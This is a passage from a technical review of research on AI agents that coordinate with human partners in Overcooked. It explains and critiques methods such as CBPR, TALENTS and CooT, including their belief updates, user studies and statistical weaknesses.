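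They isolate the problem in a toy game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb, and Bob has to name the animal. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so the two need no agreement beforehand. Yet Bobs trained by self-play fail with unfamiliar Alices, because each has seen only the few bulbs that its own Alice lights. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random gets a perfect score with every Alice. In this game, Bob needs only varied training and never has to adapt to a partner.

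This supports training with varied partners, and some of the benefit should carry over to people who change during play. If a person starts leaving plates on the counters halfway through a game, an agent that has practised with cluttered counters can respond to the plates without detecting that the person has changed. Variety helps less when the right move depends on what the person will do next and that can't be predicted from the state of the kitchen, as when two cooks are about to enter the ring from opposite ends.

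Gessler and colleagues also built kitchens in which agents must work out a code with their partner during the game. Only one player can see the sign that shows the recipe. The other has to cook, and the two cannot talk. An onion on the middle counter could mean anything, so they have to try a signal, deliver a soup, and find out whether it was right. In the simpler of these kitchens, self-play agents scored 145 with copies of themselves and −81 with separately trained agents, because wrong deliveries lost points. FCP agents scored 35 and 6, and in the wider version 95 and 23. All the partners were programs, and Gessler and colleagues say that their FCP pool was rather small and that a larger one might do better. The method may also have a deeper problem here. Each FCP agent has learned to adjust to partners who keep their habits, so when two of them meet, neither has practice with a partner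 who is adjusting too.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), builds an FCP-style pool from six self-play agents, but trains both the pool and the new agent on many randomly generated kitchens. The new agent has a memory, and during training it must also predict the next state of the kitchen from the play so far and its own move. To do this well, it has to anticipate its partner's move. The agent did better with program partners when it was trained with this extra task.

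CECP's pool is about as varied as FCP's and less varied than CoMeDi's. On a measure of how much the members' moves differ in the same situation, it scores 0.30 across the five standard kitchens, against 0.31 for FCP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. Its advantage over FCP therefore probably comes from the variety of kitchens it trains in and the prediction task. However, Sarkar and colleagues distrust this kind of statistical measure because it counts trivial differences. Varied layouts alone were not enough in a simpler game, where two players must meet at one of two goals. An agent trained across many layouts with only copies of itself scored about half as much as CECP when both the partner and the goals were new.

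In their user study, 73 people each played one short game with every agent in one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The agents came in random order, and the researchers randomly picked one of eight trained copies for each method. CECP scored significantly higher than all its competitors, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and most of them had trained in the one being played. Participants also rated it highest for adapting to them, and as less frustrating and less often in the way.

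### What a single short game can show

A short first game fairly tests how well an agent and a stranger work together at the start. Its score is close to what the 2019 study calls $S(\pi,h_0)$, the score before the person has got used to the agent. Random order also spreads the benefit of general practice evenly over the agents. But the game gives little information about $S(\pi,h_\pi)$, the score once the person has settled in, because it ends when they have hardly begun to adapt. In the CoMeDi study, teams served fewer than five dishes per round, so a person who changed their routine halfway would affect perhaps two of them.

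People also carry habits from one agent to the next. The rising scores in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* show that people got better at the game, but not how they adjusted to any one agent, because each game came with a new one. Sarkar and colleagues had each person play two rounds with the same agent, so comparing the rounds could reveal some of this adjustment, but they report average scores.

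Ratings of adaptation are also hard to interpret, because an agent that only reacts to where a person is standing can seem adaptive. One participant wrote that the CoMeDi agent adapted to their moves as if it could see the future, although it could not remember any of them. In the GAMMA study, a participant who had started leaving onions on the counter noticed that the agent then did the same, and concluded that it had learned from them. That agent had a memory, so it may have learned this from the participant, but it may instead have learned in training what to do when there are onions on a counter.

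Yu and colleagues gave people more time. Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, first played freely with the agents and ranked them by helpfulness, then tried to score as high as possible. Yu and colleagues warn that people may adapt to the agent in the second stage. In the two easiest kitchens, all the agents scored about the same in that stage, although people had clearly preferred the agent trained with private rewards in free play. People may have been making up for the weaker agents' faults, but the scores could also be close because those kitchens are easy.

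### Do these agents settle for a compromise?

An agent trained to maximise its average score over many partners might learn one cautious behaviour that works tolerably with everyone, without adapting to each partner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the partners go clockwise round the ring and half anticlockwise. Matching the partner's direction earns 10 points per trip, clashing earns nothing, and waiting in a corner until the partner has passed earns 6. Always going clockwise averages 5 points per trip, so an agent that cannot tell its partners apart will always wait, and earns 120 points in 20 trips. If it could recognise its partner after waiting for two trips, it could match the partner's direction on the other 18 and earn 192.

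Yu and colleagues describe an agent that ignores its partner. In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, players can make onion soup or tomato soup, and onion soup is quicker. All the programs in the FCP pool learned to make only onion soup, and so did the agent trained with them. When a person put tomatoes in the pot, the agent added onions and ruined the soup. With a scripted partner that only placed tomatoes, it scored 16, while an agent trained on a pool with private rewards scored 278. The first pool was too narrow, and more variety fixed the problem, so the case supports training with many partners as long as the pool covers what people want to do.

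User scores partly answer the objection. People in the CoMeDi study followed at least three different conventions, yet the agent did well on average, and CECP beat every competitor in kitchens that were new to it. An agent that ignored its partner should have done badly with some of these people. But an agent can also score well by doing most of the work itself and staying out of the way. One participant said the CoMeDi agent in Cramped Room could probably have earned the same score alone.

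Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence. They paired CECP agents with programs saved early, midway and late in training, and looked at what the agents did in the same kitchen state with each. If $A$ is the agent's action and $Z$ the partner's stage of training, they computed

$$I(A;Z\mid S=s)=\tfrac13\sum_{z}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,z)\,\big\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and $\bar\pi$ is the agent's average behaviour over the three stages. The result is zero if the agent acts the same way with everyone. It was above chance for every agent in all five kitchens. In Coordination Ring, for example, when one pot needed a single onion and the other needed two, the agent tended to put its onion in the second pot if its partner was skilled, presumably because the partner would add the last one. With a weak partner,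 it finished the first pot itself.

So these agents do not treat all partners alike. But each partner in this test had the same skill throughout, and an agent that has only met such partners may be slow to notice a change. Suppose one type of partner goes clockwise on 90% of trips, and another goes anticlockwise on 90%. If partners never change, the best approach is to add up the evidence from every trip. After ten clockwise trips, the odds that the partner is the clockwise type are about 3.5 billion to one. If the partner then switches, it takes ten anticlockwise trips to bring the odds back to even. An agent that allowed for a 5% chance of a change before each trip would favour anticlockwise after two. Trained networks do not calculate like this, and their memories are imperfect, so a real agent may notice sooner, though its training gives it no particular reason to.

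The GAMMA researchers also tried giving their agent an explicit estimate of its partner's $z$, so that it could adjust to the person during play. The agent learned faster at first, but its scores fell as training went on, which they attribute to the agent relying too much on the encoder. They left the estimate out of their main experiments.

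## An agent that guesses which job the human is doing now

Agents trained with varied partners have to work out what kind of cook they are playing with, but their training does not prepare them for a partner who changes during play. Collaborative Bayesian Policy Reuse (CBPR) explicitly estimates which job the human is doing and updates that estimate at every time step. In *Beyond Single Stationary Policies*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) assume that people often change what they are doing but choose from a short list of recurring jobs, such as filling the pots or delivering the soup. If that is right, the agent only has to recognise the current job and have a good response ready.

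An agent that ignores its partner's job can end a game without serving any soup. *PopGen* (2026) paired several agents with programs that do only half of the cooking, and counted what each agent did per game. When the partner plated and served soup but never fetched an onion, the self-play agent put no onions in the pot, so there was nothing to serve. When the partner only loaded the pot, the self-play agent picked up a dish about 22 times per game but never served a soup. PopGen's own agent put about five onions in the pot when its partner served, and served about eight soups when its partner filled the pot and started it cooking. Each partner kept one job throughout, so the counts show that noticing a partner's job helps, but not whether noticing a change of job does.

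### Strategy matching, a forerunner

In an earlier paper, *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022) took their list of strategies from recorded games between pairs of people, which Carroll and colleagues had collected. They rewrote each game as a sequence of subtasks, such as picking up a dish or placing an onion, compressed the sequences with a statistical model, and grouped similar ones together. They treated each group as one strategy and trained one agent for each.

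During play, their agent, MESH, checks how well each strategy predicts the person's moves. A strategy collects a penalty whenever the person makes a move that it considered less likely than some other move. Old penalties fade, so the agent's belief can follow a person who changes strategy. The trained agents then vote on the next move, and those with smaller penalties get more weight. If $\tilde d_k$ is strategy $k$'s share of all the penalties and there are $K$ strategies, its weight is

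$$w_k=\frac{1-\tilde d_k}{K-1}.$$

With three strategies, even one that has predicted every move gets only half the vote, so MESH blends the strategies instead of committing to one.

In the user study, 125 people played 60-second games in five kitchens, once with MESH and once with an agent trained in the 2019 way with a single imitator. Teams with MESH served significantly more orders in Cramped Room (p = .009) and Forced Coordination (p < .001). The difference was not significant in the other three kitchens, and in Coordination Ring people preferred the older agent. Zhao and colleagues suspect that in these kitchens their separate agents behaved much like the single one.

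MESH tries to follow the same team strategy as the person. Zhao and colleagues point out that the best partner sometimes follows a different strategy, and in their simulations some teams with matching strategies scored worse than mismatched ones. CBPR avoids this problem by training an agent to complement each job.

### How CBPR works

Wang and colleagues list the jobs for each kitchen before any game. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages, the jobs are placing onions in the pot, delivering soup, doing both, and "others". In a fourth kitchen, Soup Coordination, they are placing tomatoes, delivering soup, making mixed orders, and "others". A program that moves at random stands in for "others", and scripts by Yu and colleagues, with some random moves added, perform the remaining jobs.

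The team then prepares three things:

- **A model of each job.** This is a small network fitted to the script's play. It gives the probability $m_j(a\mid s)$ that someone doing job $j$ makes move $a$ in kitchen state $s$.
- **A specialist for each job.** This is an agent trained by reinforcement learning with the script for that job as its partner.
- **A record of scores.** Every specialist plays 50 games with every script, and a bell curve summarises the scores of each pairing.

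Wang and colleagues note that the job models could be fitted to recordings of people, but they used no human play to build CBPR in these experiments.

During the game, the agent keeps a queue $Q$ of the partner's latest moves, together with the kitchen state in which the partner made each one. When the queue is full, each new move pushes out the oldest. At every step, the agent multiplies its belief in each job by the probability of the whole queue under that job:

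$$b_t(j)=\frac{b_{t-1}(j)\prod_{(s,a)\in Q}m_j(a\mid s)}{\sum_{i}b_{t-1}(i)\prod_{(s,a)\in Q}m_i(a\mid s)}.$$

The agent also has a belief $c(j)$ carried over from earlier games with this partner. It blends the two, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\bar b_t(j)=\lambda^t c(j)+(1-\lambda^t)\,b_t(j).$$

Earlier games count most at the start because $\lambda^t$ shrinks with time. With $\lambda=0.9$, the carried-over belief has 12% of the weight at step 20 and almost none at step 100. With $\lambda=0.99$, it still has 37% at step 100. The blended belief then replaces $b_t$ in the next update.

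Finally, the agent chooses which specialist makes the next move. Let $U$ be the score of a whole game, and let $\bar U$ be the highest average score that any one specialist can expect under the current belief. The agent picks the specialist with the best chance of beating it:

$$\pi_t=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_j \bar b_t(j)\,\Pr(U>\bar U\mid j,\pi).$$

At the end of the game, the agent does one more Bayesian update, based on how likely the game's score was under each job, and the resulting belief becomes the new $c$. Wang and colleagues also say that they keep training the specialists on the games played so far.

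### One update by hand

In this example, which uses invented numbers, there are two jobs, filling and delivering, and the queue holds only three moves. At step 20, the agent gives filling a probability of 0.8, and the belief carried over from earlier games was 0.9. The person has just gone to fetch a dish.

| Move | Probability if filling | Probability if delivering |
|---|---|---|
| Steps towards the dishes | 0.5 | 0.4 |
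| Picks up a dish | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Carries it towards the pot | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Multiplying by the earlier belief gives 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for filling and 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020 for delivering. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.29 and 0.71. The blend with $\lambda=0.9$ gives the carried-over belief 12% of the weight, which lowers the probability of delivering slightly, to 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.88 × 0.71 = 0.64. At step 5, the carried-over belief would have had 59% of the weight, and the probability of delivering after the same moves would have been only 0.35.

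Suppose the agent is choosing between two specialists. The pot-filling specialist, trained with a partner that delivers, averages 180 points with a deliverer and 40 with a filler. The other, trained with a partner that fills the pots, averages 200 with a filler and 60 with a deliverer. All the scores have a standard deviation of 20. Under the new belief, the expected score is about 130 for the pot-filling specialist and 110 for the other, so $\bar U$ is 130. The pot-filling specialist takes over because it has a 64% chance of beating that score, compared with 36% for the other.

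This rule can favour a riskier specialist with a lower expected score. Suppose a third specialist averages 135 points whatever the partner does. It has the highest expected score but only a 50% chance of beating 135, while the pot-filling specialist still has about a 63% chance. CBPR would pick the pot-filling specialist, even though its expected score is about five points lower.

### How fast the belief can turn

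In an ordinary Bayesian update, each move counts once. In CBPR, a move stays in the queue for several steps and the agent multiplies in its likelihood again at each one, so with a queue of 20 it counts 20 times. This makes the agent much more confident than the evidence justifies.

Suppose each move is twice as likely under the job the person is doing as under the other job. If the person fills pots for 100 steps and then switches to delivering, the formula for $b_t$ alone would take about 110 more steps to give the two jobs equal probability. An agent that slow would be wrong most of the time with a partner who switched every 100 steps.

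Blending in the carried-over belief prevents this. With $\lambda=0.9$ and a carried-over belief of one half for each job, the belief in delivering cannot fall below about one in 75,000 by step 100. Once most of the queue consists of new moves, the repeated counting helps the agent, and delivering becomes the more likely job about 14 steps after the switch. Wang and colleagues present the blend as a way to use earlier games, but in their formulas it also keeps the agent from locking on to one job. The protection fades as $\lambda^t$ shrinks, and it is weaker if the person did only one job in earlier games. The protection from a fixed-share rule, which gives every job a little belief at each step, does not fade.

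### Programs that switch jobs on a schedule

Wang and colleagues first paired CBPR with programs that changed job every two episodes, every episode, every 200 steps or every 100 steps, with each episode lasting 600 steps. They ran each test for 50 consecutive episodes in each of the four kitchens and repeated it with five random seeds. They compared CBPR with agents they had retrained themselves using self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and the 2019 method, which trains an agent with an imitator of human play.

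CBPR scored higher than the other agents in most cases. The imitation-trained agent did much worse. The scores of the self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents varied widely from episode to episode because they could work with partners doing some jobs but not others. Self-play agents sometimes scored zero.

The test favoured CBPR because the partners switched among the same kind of scripted jobs that its models and specialists had trained on. CBPR only had to recognise each new job, while its competitors had trained with other programs and may never have encountered such partners. Part of CBPR's lead therefore probably comes from familiarity and would have appeared even if the partners had never switched. Comparing each agent's score with switching partners to its score with the same scripts held fixed would separate the effect of familiarity from the ability to handle switches. Every agent's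 input was a description of the current kitchen, so the Fictitious Co-Play agent seems to have lacked the memory of the game that Yu and colleagues recommend.

The experiment shows that CBPR can follow a partner who changes jobs, which is a harder test than a fixed partner. Since the switches were all scheduled, it provides no evidence about a partner who starts delivering because the agent keeps leaving soup in the pot.

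In a second test, the partners were early, middle and late self-play copies like those in a Fictitious Co-Play pool. CBPR still scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play, especially with weak partners. The self-play agent did extremely well with a skilled partner in Asymmetric Advantages, where it had learned only to carry onions to the pot by the shortest path. When a weak partner failed to deliver the finished soup, the agent stood and waited.

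### The queue and the catch-all job

The team also used partners of different skill to choose the settings. They tried queues of 5, 10, 20 and 50 moves, and 20 worked best overall. The value of $\lambda$ made little difference in Cramped Room and somewhat more in complicated kitchens. But these partners did not switch jobs. The best queue for a partner who switches often may well be shorter, since old moves are more likely to come from a job the partner has left.

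The choice of jobs mattered much more. In Soup Coordination, the team varied the number of jobs on the list and then removed "others". The scores are averages over ten episodes.

| Partner's skill | 7 jobs and "others" | 5 jobs and "others" | 3 jobs and "others" | 3 jobs, no "others" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 620.3 | 600.7 | 647.7 | 622.8 |
| Medium | 757.8 | 735.8 | 717.1 | 607.3 |
| Low | 689.8 | 680.5 | 668.9 | 40.0 |

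Reducing the number of jobs from seven to three made little difference. Scores with skilled partners varied so much between episodes (standard deviations of 159 to 234) that the differences between versions of the agent are not meaningful. Removing the "others" category cut the score with weak partners from 668.9 to 40.0. Without it, the agent has to treat an incompetent partner as doing one of the three jobs, and it presumably waits for work that never arrives.

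The specialist for "others" had trained with a partner that moved at random, so it must have learned to do nearly everything itself. With this specialist available, the team scored about as well with a weak partner as with a skilled one. This suggests that a good part of CBPR's strength in this kitchen comes from having a specialist that can cook alone, which fits poorly with the paper's argument that a set of specialists beats one all-purpose agent. Wang and colleagues do not report results for an agent that always used the "others" specialist, which would be a useful comparison.

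### Twenty-five volunteers

For the study with people, Wang and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers, 20 men and 5 women aged 21 to 34, from a local university. They assigned each person at random to one of the four kitchens, or about six people per kitchen. Almost none knew Overcooked, so everyone received instructions and played at least five practice rounds. The volunteers then played with CBPR and the other agents. Wang and colleagues report two episodes per volunteer, presumably with each agent.

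CBPR scored significantly higher than its three competitors in nine of twelve comparisons across four kitchens. Four of those differences were significant at p < .001, two at p < .01 and three at p < .05. The other three comparisons showed no significant difference.

These results are weaker than they look. The team used a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of scores, and tested only for an advantage to CBPR. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-values. The paper mentions no correction for the twelve comparisons, and only the four strongest results would certainly remain significant with both a two-sided test and a correction. The test also assumes that the two sets of scores come from different people, but the same volunteers played with all the agents.

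The four strongest results have p-values lower than this test can give for two groups of six scores. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/924, or about .0011, which occurs when every score with one agent beats every score with the other. Either some kitchens had more than six volunteers, or the team counted each person's episodes as separate data points.

A bigger problem is that the study measured total reward, which shows that people scored well with CBPR but not why. The team did not report how often people changed jobs, how often the agent guessed the job correctly, or how long the agent took to recover after a change. *CooT* counts the episodes its agent needs to return to its usual score after a swap, although its partners are programs. The practice rounds probably also removed much of the change in how people play as they learn the game.

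Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail. The agent is holding a dish, ready to serve, when the person takes the soup. CBPR puts the dish down and starts on the next batch of onions, the Fictitious Co-Play agent hesitates until the person has served the soup, and the imitation-trained agent keeps holding its dish. CBPR should behave this way, but an agent could do the same without guessing the person's job, because it can see that the soup has left the pot.

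*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested whether the guess itself helps by removing it from an otherwise identical agent, with people playing in five kitchens. The full agent predicts what the person will do next and chooses its own move to fit, for example by preparing onions when it expects the person to deliver the soup. It had the highest average score in all five kitchens, and the version without prediction had the lowest. The full agent's lead was statistically significant in most comparisons, using a two-sided test corrected for multiple comparisons. This is stronger evidence that anticipating a person's job is useful than CBPR's own study provides, though it concerns a different agent.

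### What the theorems assume

Wang and colleagues also offer two theorems. They divide play into segments and assume the person follows one fixed policy within each. The first theorem is that the agent's choice of reply will settle even if the person's policy changes between segments. The proof requires the person to keep the same policy until the agent has settled, and it gives no bound on how long that takes. The paper's claim of "rapid convergence" therefore rests on the experiments.

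The proof is also limited to the belief that the agent carries from one game to the next and updates from final scores. It does not cover the belief that the agent mostly relies on during a game, which it updates from the queue of moves. The argument is that a Bayesian belief stays the same on average when it is updated, and that a bounded quantity with this property must eventually settle. But the belief could settle on the wrong value, because if two jobs led to the same scores with the specialist in use, the agent could never tell them apart from those scores.

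The second theorem compares CBPR with an agent that keeps using the best reply to the person's earlier job. In the long run, CBPR should do at least as well in later segments. This is a weak comparison, since the other agent never adjusts. The proof also assumes that CBPR's belief has already settled on the new job, although in the theorem the agent has only seen play from before the change. It also requires the list of jobs to contain everything the person might do. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues say this assumption is too strong to be fully met in practice, and suggest adding simple policies that always take the same action.

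In both theorems and in the switching tests, the person's changes don't depend on what the agent does. But a real person may be delivering soup only because the agent is always at the onions. CBPR would then conclude that the person's job is delivering and pick the pot-filling specialist, which gives the person a reason to keep delivering. The agent would guess correctly at every step, but the pair would never try a better way to divide the work.

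### From a correct guess to a useful move

In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) compared CBPR's way of updating the belief with their own method in seven kitchens. They replaced the hand-written jobs with groups of program partners that play well together, and trained one specialist per group. Their own method, which picks a specialist by predicting the partner's next subtask, scored higher on average. But CBPR's update most often chose the "correct" move, meaning the one that the partner's original training partner would have made. It may still have scored lower because a few badly timed moves, such as blocking a corridor, lowered the score more than many harmless ones.

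The study gives some support for using several specialists. Ni and colleagues' method did as well as or better than a single agent trained with all the partners in six of the seven kitchens, and in all seven when the players could see only part of the kitchen. All the partners were programs that kept the same strategy, and with them scores generally rose as the agent looked further back, up to the whole 400-step game. Ni and colleagues expect a shorter window to be more flexible when a partner shifts between strategies, but they did not test this.

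The agent also has to act on a correct guess. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in which a large language model chooses skills that take many steps to carry out. Such an agent can detect that its partner has changed jobs and still finish what it was doing. Goel and colleagues count how often an agent identifies its partner's skill correctly but continues with a skill of its own that doesn't fit.

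Their agent estimates the partner's skill with a Bayesian update much like CBPR's. It regularly restarts the estimate from a count of the skills the partner has completed, adding one to each count so that no skill's probability drops to zero. It interrupts its own work only when the partner's recent moves are unlikely under a guess that had been stable and confident. In two Overcooked kitchens with partners controlled by programs, this reduced the mismatch between the agent's guess and its actions and sped up recovery after a partner changed strategy. Agents with simpler replanning rules earned similar rewards but made more than 100 new plans per episode, roughly a hundred times as many. CBPR avoids the delay more crudely, by choosing a specialist again at every step, which takes little compute when the specialists are small networks.

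## Agents tested by swapping the partner without warning

CBPR was tested with partners that switched among the kind of scripted jobs it had trained with. A harder test replaces the partner mid-game with a program the agent has never played with. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran this test on an agent called TALENTS in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*. A fuller account, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, appeared at NeurIPS the same year. The team derives a list of strategies from recorded games, so TALENTS does not need a hand-written list of jobs. During play, the agent keeps estimating which strategy best fits its partner.

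### Learning the strategies from recorded games

The team used a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, three cooking stations, orders that expire and food that burns. All the recorded players were programs, and many had built-in preferences. In the conference version, a program might gain 20 extra points or lose 30 each time it washed a plate. Other programs favored or avoided chopping, grilling or putting rice in the pot. Each set of recordings contained 500 to 700 games of 2,400 steps.

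The team then trains a generative model like GAMMA's. Its encoder $q$ turns 50 steps of a player's behaviour, $\tau$, into eight numbers, $z$, and its decoder $p$ predicts the next 50 actions, $a$, from $z$ and the current observation $o$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\big[\log p(a\mid z,o)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\big\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, with weight $\beta$, keeps $z$ close to a bell-shaped distribution $p(z)$, as in GAMMA.

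Players with similar habits lie close together in this eight-dimensional space, so the team clusters the points and treats each cluster as one type of partner. To choose the number of clusters, they measure how much closer the points lie to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. In the Open kitchen, the best number was 11.

Finally, the team trains one agent to work with all the types. For each type, they draw a $z$ from its cluster and use the decoder as the partner. They also tell the agent which cluster the partner came from. The agent learns which of its 27 actions to favour or avoid with each type, and it practises more often with types it handles badly.

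To test whether the clusters help, the team trained agents with different numbers of clusters for the Open kitchen and paired them with programs as partners. An agent with one cluster, which cannot tell its partners apart, scored 651 points. The score was 866 with 11 clusters, but only 620 with four and 649 with 16. Telling partners apart can evidently help, but only if the groups are well chosen.

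### The fixed-share rule

In a real game, nobody tells the agent which type it has. It gives each of the $K$ clusters a weight and updates the weights at every step. If the partner takes action $a$, the loss of cluster $c$ is $\ell_c=-\log p(a\mid z_c,o)$, which is large when the cluster considered the action unlikely. The update has two parts:

$$\tilde w_c=\frac{w_c\,e^{-\eta\ell_c}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta\ell_j}},\qquad w_c^{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

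The first part shifts weight towards the clusters that predicted the action well. With $\eta=1$ it is Bayes' rule, and a smaller $\eta$ makes each action count for less. The second part, the "fixed share", takes a fraction $\alpha$ of all the weight and divides it equally among the clusters. The agent then plays the reply it learned for the cluster with the most weight.

Without the second part, the rule assumes that the partner keeps the same type all game. Each cluster's weight then depends on its total loss since the first step, so when the partner changes, the cluster that now fits has to make up the old one's entire lead, as with the partner who changes direction in the ring.

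### Turning a belief round

In this example with invented numbers, there are two types of partner, and each action the partner takes is twice as likely under its actual type as under the other. The partner plays as the first type for 100 actions and then as the second. For simplicity, $\eta$ is 1.

Without sharing, the odds double with every action, so after 100 actions they favour the first type by $2^{100}$ to one. Each later action halves them, so the second type leads only after 101 more actions.

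Now suppose the agent shares out 2% of the weight at each step, giving each type 1%. The second type's weight then never falls below about 2%, however long the first type has been in the lead.

| Actions since the switch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the second type, with 2% shared | 2% | 5% | 10% | 19% | 32% | 49% | 65% |
| Weight of the second type, without sharing | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

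With sharing, the second type leads after six actions instead of 101. If the partner had played as the first type for 1,000 actions, the agent would still need six actions with sharing but 1,001 without it.

The drawback is that chance can mislead the agent. Suppose there are only two possible actions, and a partner of the first type picks the typical one two times in three. The probability that it picks the other action six times in a row is one in 729. Such a run would start about twice in a game of 2,400 steps, and each time the agent would wrongly conclude that its partner had changed.

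The team's own settings in the conference version ($\alpha = 0.4$, $\eta = 0.2$) share far more than 2%. With these values, the influence of each action fades by roughly 40% per step, so the last four steps carry about 87% of the evidence. The game runs at ten steps per second, so TALENTS bases its estimate of the partner almost entirely on the last half-second. In the example above, the estimate would switch after two actions, but it would never give either type a probability above about 55%. It is therefore closer to CBPR's guess about the partner's current job than to a description of the person's lasting habits.

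Fixed share has a mathematical guarantee about how well the clusters predict the partner's actions. The guarantee does not cover the cooking score, which also depends on how good the agent's replies are. Li and colleagues nevertheless take it to mean that, with a truly new partner, the agent will at worst perform as well as the best reply to the most similar strategy in its training.

### The swap at step 1,200

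The team first tested TALENTS with 12 unfamiliar programs that each kept one preference throughout the game. They compared it with a GAMMA agent and an agent trained directly on the pool of programs, without a generative model. These scores are from the workshop paper and are averaged over agents trained on three different pools.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Trained directly on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
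| Open | 461 | 418 | 387 |
| Hallway | 688 | 377 | 232 |
| Ring | 547 | 454 | 90 |
| Forced Coordination | 28 | 41 | 70 |

TALENTS won clearly in three kitchens and came last in Forced Coordination. In each row of the results table, the best score is significantly higher than the second best. The team suggests that strictly divided work in Forced Coordination leaves little room for adapting to different partners. TALENTS also practised with many incompetent partners, and in a kitchen where nobody can finish a dish alone, those games earned hardly any points to learn from. Training also favoured difficult partners, which made this worse.

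The simpler method can do much better with a different pool. When the team retrained the agents for the conference paper, the agent trained directly on the programs with built-in preferences scored 640 in Ring, almost the same as TALENTS, which scored 648.

A program with one preference played the first 1,200 steps of a 2,400-step game, and then a program with a different preference replaced it. Both were new to the agent. A version of TALENTS that lacked only the sharing step earned noticeably less than the full version in the second half, on average over the four kitchens. Li and colleagues attribute this to an "irrecoverably strong bias" towards the first partner. In the full version, the cluster with the most weight changed after the swap.

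The timing of the swap helps explain why the bias was irrecoverable. Without sharing, a lead built up over 1,200 steps takes about 1,200 steps to undo if the evidence is equally strong in both halves, and by then the game is over. An earlier swap would have done less harm to the version without sharing. The comparison is good evidence that an agent that estimates its partner's type needs some way to forget. It does not show how much a swap hurts an agent that makes no estimate, such as the one trained directly on the pool.

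### Four minutes with a person

For the study with people, the team recruited 119 participants online and randomly assigned each to the Hallway, Open or Forced Coordination kitchen. After practising alone, each person played a four-minute game with each of the three agents, in random order. After each game, they filled in questionnaires on workload, fluency, trust, coordination and satisfaction, using a seven-point scale.

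Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either other agent (overall effect of agent type, F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003). People also rated TALENTS higher than the agent trained directly on the pool for fluency (p = .02 overall) and trust (p = .04 overall). The researchers report no such advantage over GAMMA in the ratings, and no significant effect on workload.

The team removed the games of inactive players and the questionnaires of people who failed attention checks, which reduced the sample. The degrees of freedom imply that the scores came from about 86 people and the ratings from about 64. The tests also pool the three kitchens, so they do not show whether TALENTS was as weak with people in Forced Coordination as it was with programs.

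People in this game take three or four actions per second, while an agent can act at all ten steps in each second. The team slowed the agents to human speed. This makes the comparison fairer, but the team acknowledges that it may interfere with the agents' long-term planning.

Four minutes is a long game for this field, and the researchers chose the length partly to see how agents adapt within a game. But they did not ask people to change strategy, and they report no measure of whether anyone did. Answers to one statement on the fluency scale, that the team's fluency had improved over time, might have shown some change, but the researchers report only the scale as a whole. The study therefore shows that people worked well with TALENTS, but not that its ability to follow a change was the reason.

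### A memory of recent games

Some agents learn about their partner over several games and do badly if they get only one. In the TALENTS team's extra comparison, an agent of this kind called PACE averaged 313 points with program partners, against 606 for TALENTS. The agent in *CooT* also works across games. It is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and its input includes a record of the last five games with the current partner. It was trained on recordings of 36 programs, each playing with an agent trained to suit it, and learned to predict that agent's next action. During play its network stays fixed, but the record changes as each finished game replaces the oldest.

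The researchers tested partner switches in the Coordination Ring kitchen with three partner programs. "Active" lost points for standing still, "Still" gained points for it, and "Dish-averse" lost points for picking up dishes. CooT played a few games with one program, and then the researchers replaced that program with another without warning. They counted how many games CooT needed to reach its usual score with the new partner.

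| First partner | Second partner | Games to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Still | 6 |
| Still | Active | 5 |
| Active | Dish-averse | 6 |
| Dish-averse | Active | 2 |
| Still | Dish-averse | 2 |
| Dish-averse | Still | 1 |

CooT took an average of 3.67 games to recover, and at most six. By the sixth game after a switch, its record contains only games with the new partner, so in the two slowest cases it recovered only once the old partner's games were gone from the record. In the fastest case it recovered during the first game, before it had finished any with the new partner. The old and new partner programs in that case probably call for much the same response. The recovery times therefore depend on how different the partners were as well as on how quickly CooT adjusts. The researchers give no recovery times for other agents, so CooT's can't be compared with theirs.

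The researchers also varied how many games the record held. The score in Coordination Ring was 34 with one or three games, 41 with five and 36 with seven. They attribute the drop at seven to outdated information, which fits the slow recoveries. But the drop is only a little larger than the usual spread between training runs (3.7 points), and the partners in that test never changed.

These recovery times are long compared with a human session. In the CooT study with people, 36 participants each played eight games in a row with each of four agents. Each set of eight took about 5.3 minutes, or 40 seconds per game. At that pace, 3.67 games take about two and a half minutes and six take four minutes. If a person changed strategy after the fourth game, the session would end before an agent that needed six games could recover. In a single four-minute game like those in the TALENTS study, CooT would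 have no finished games with its partner to draw on.

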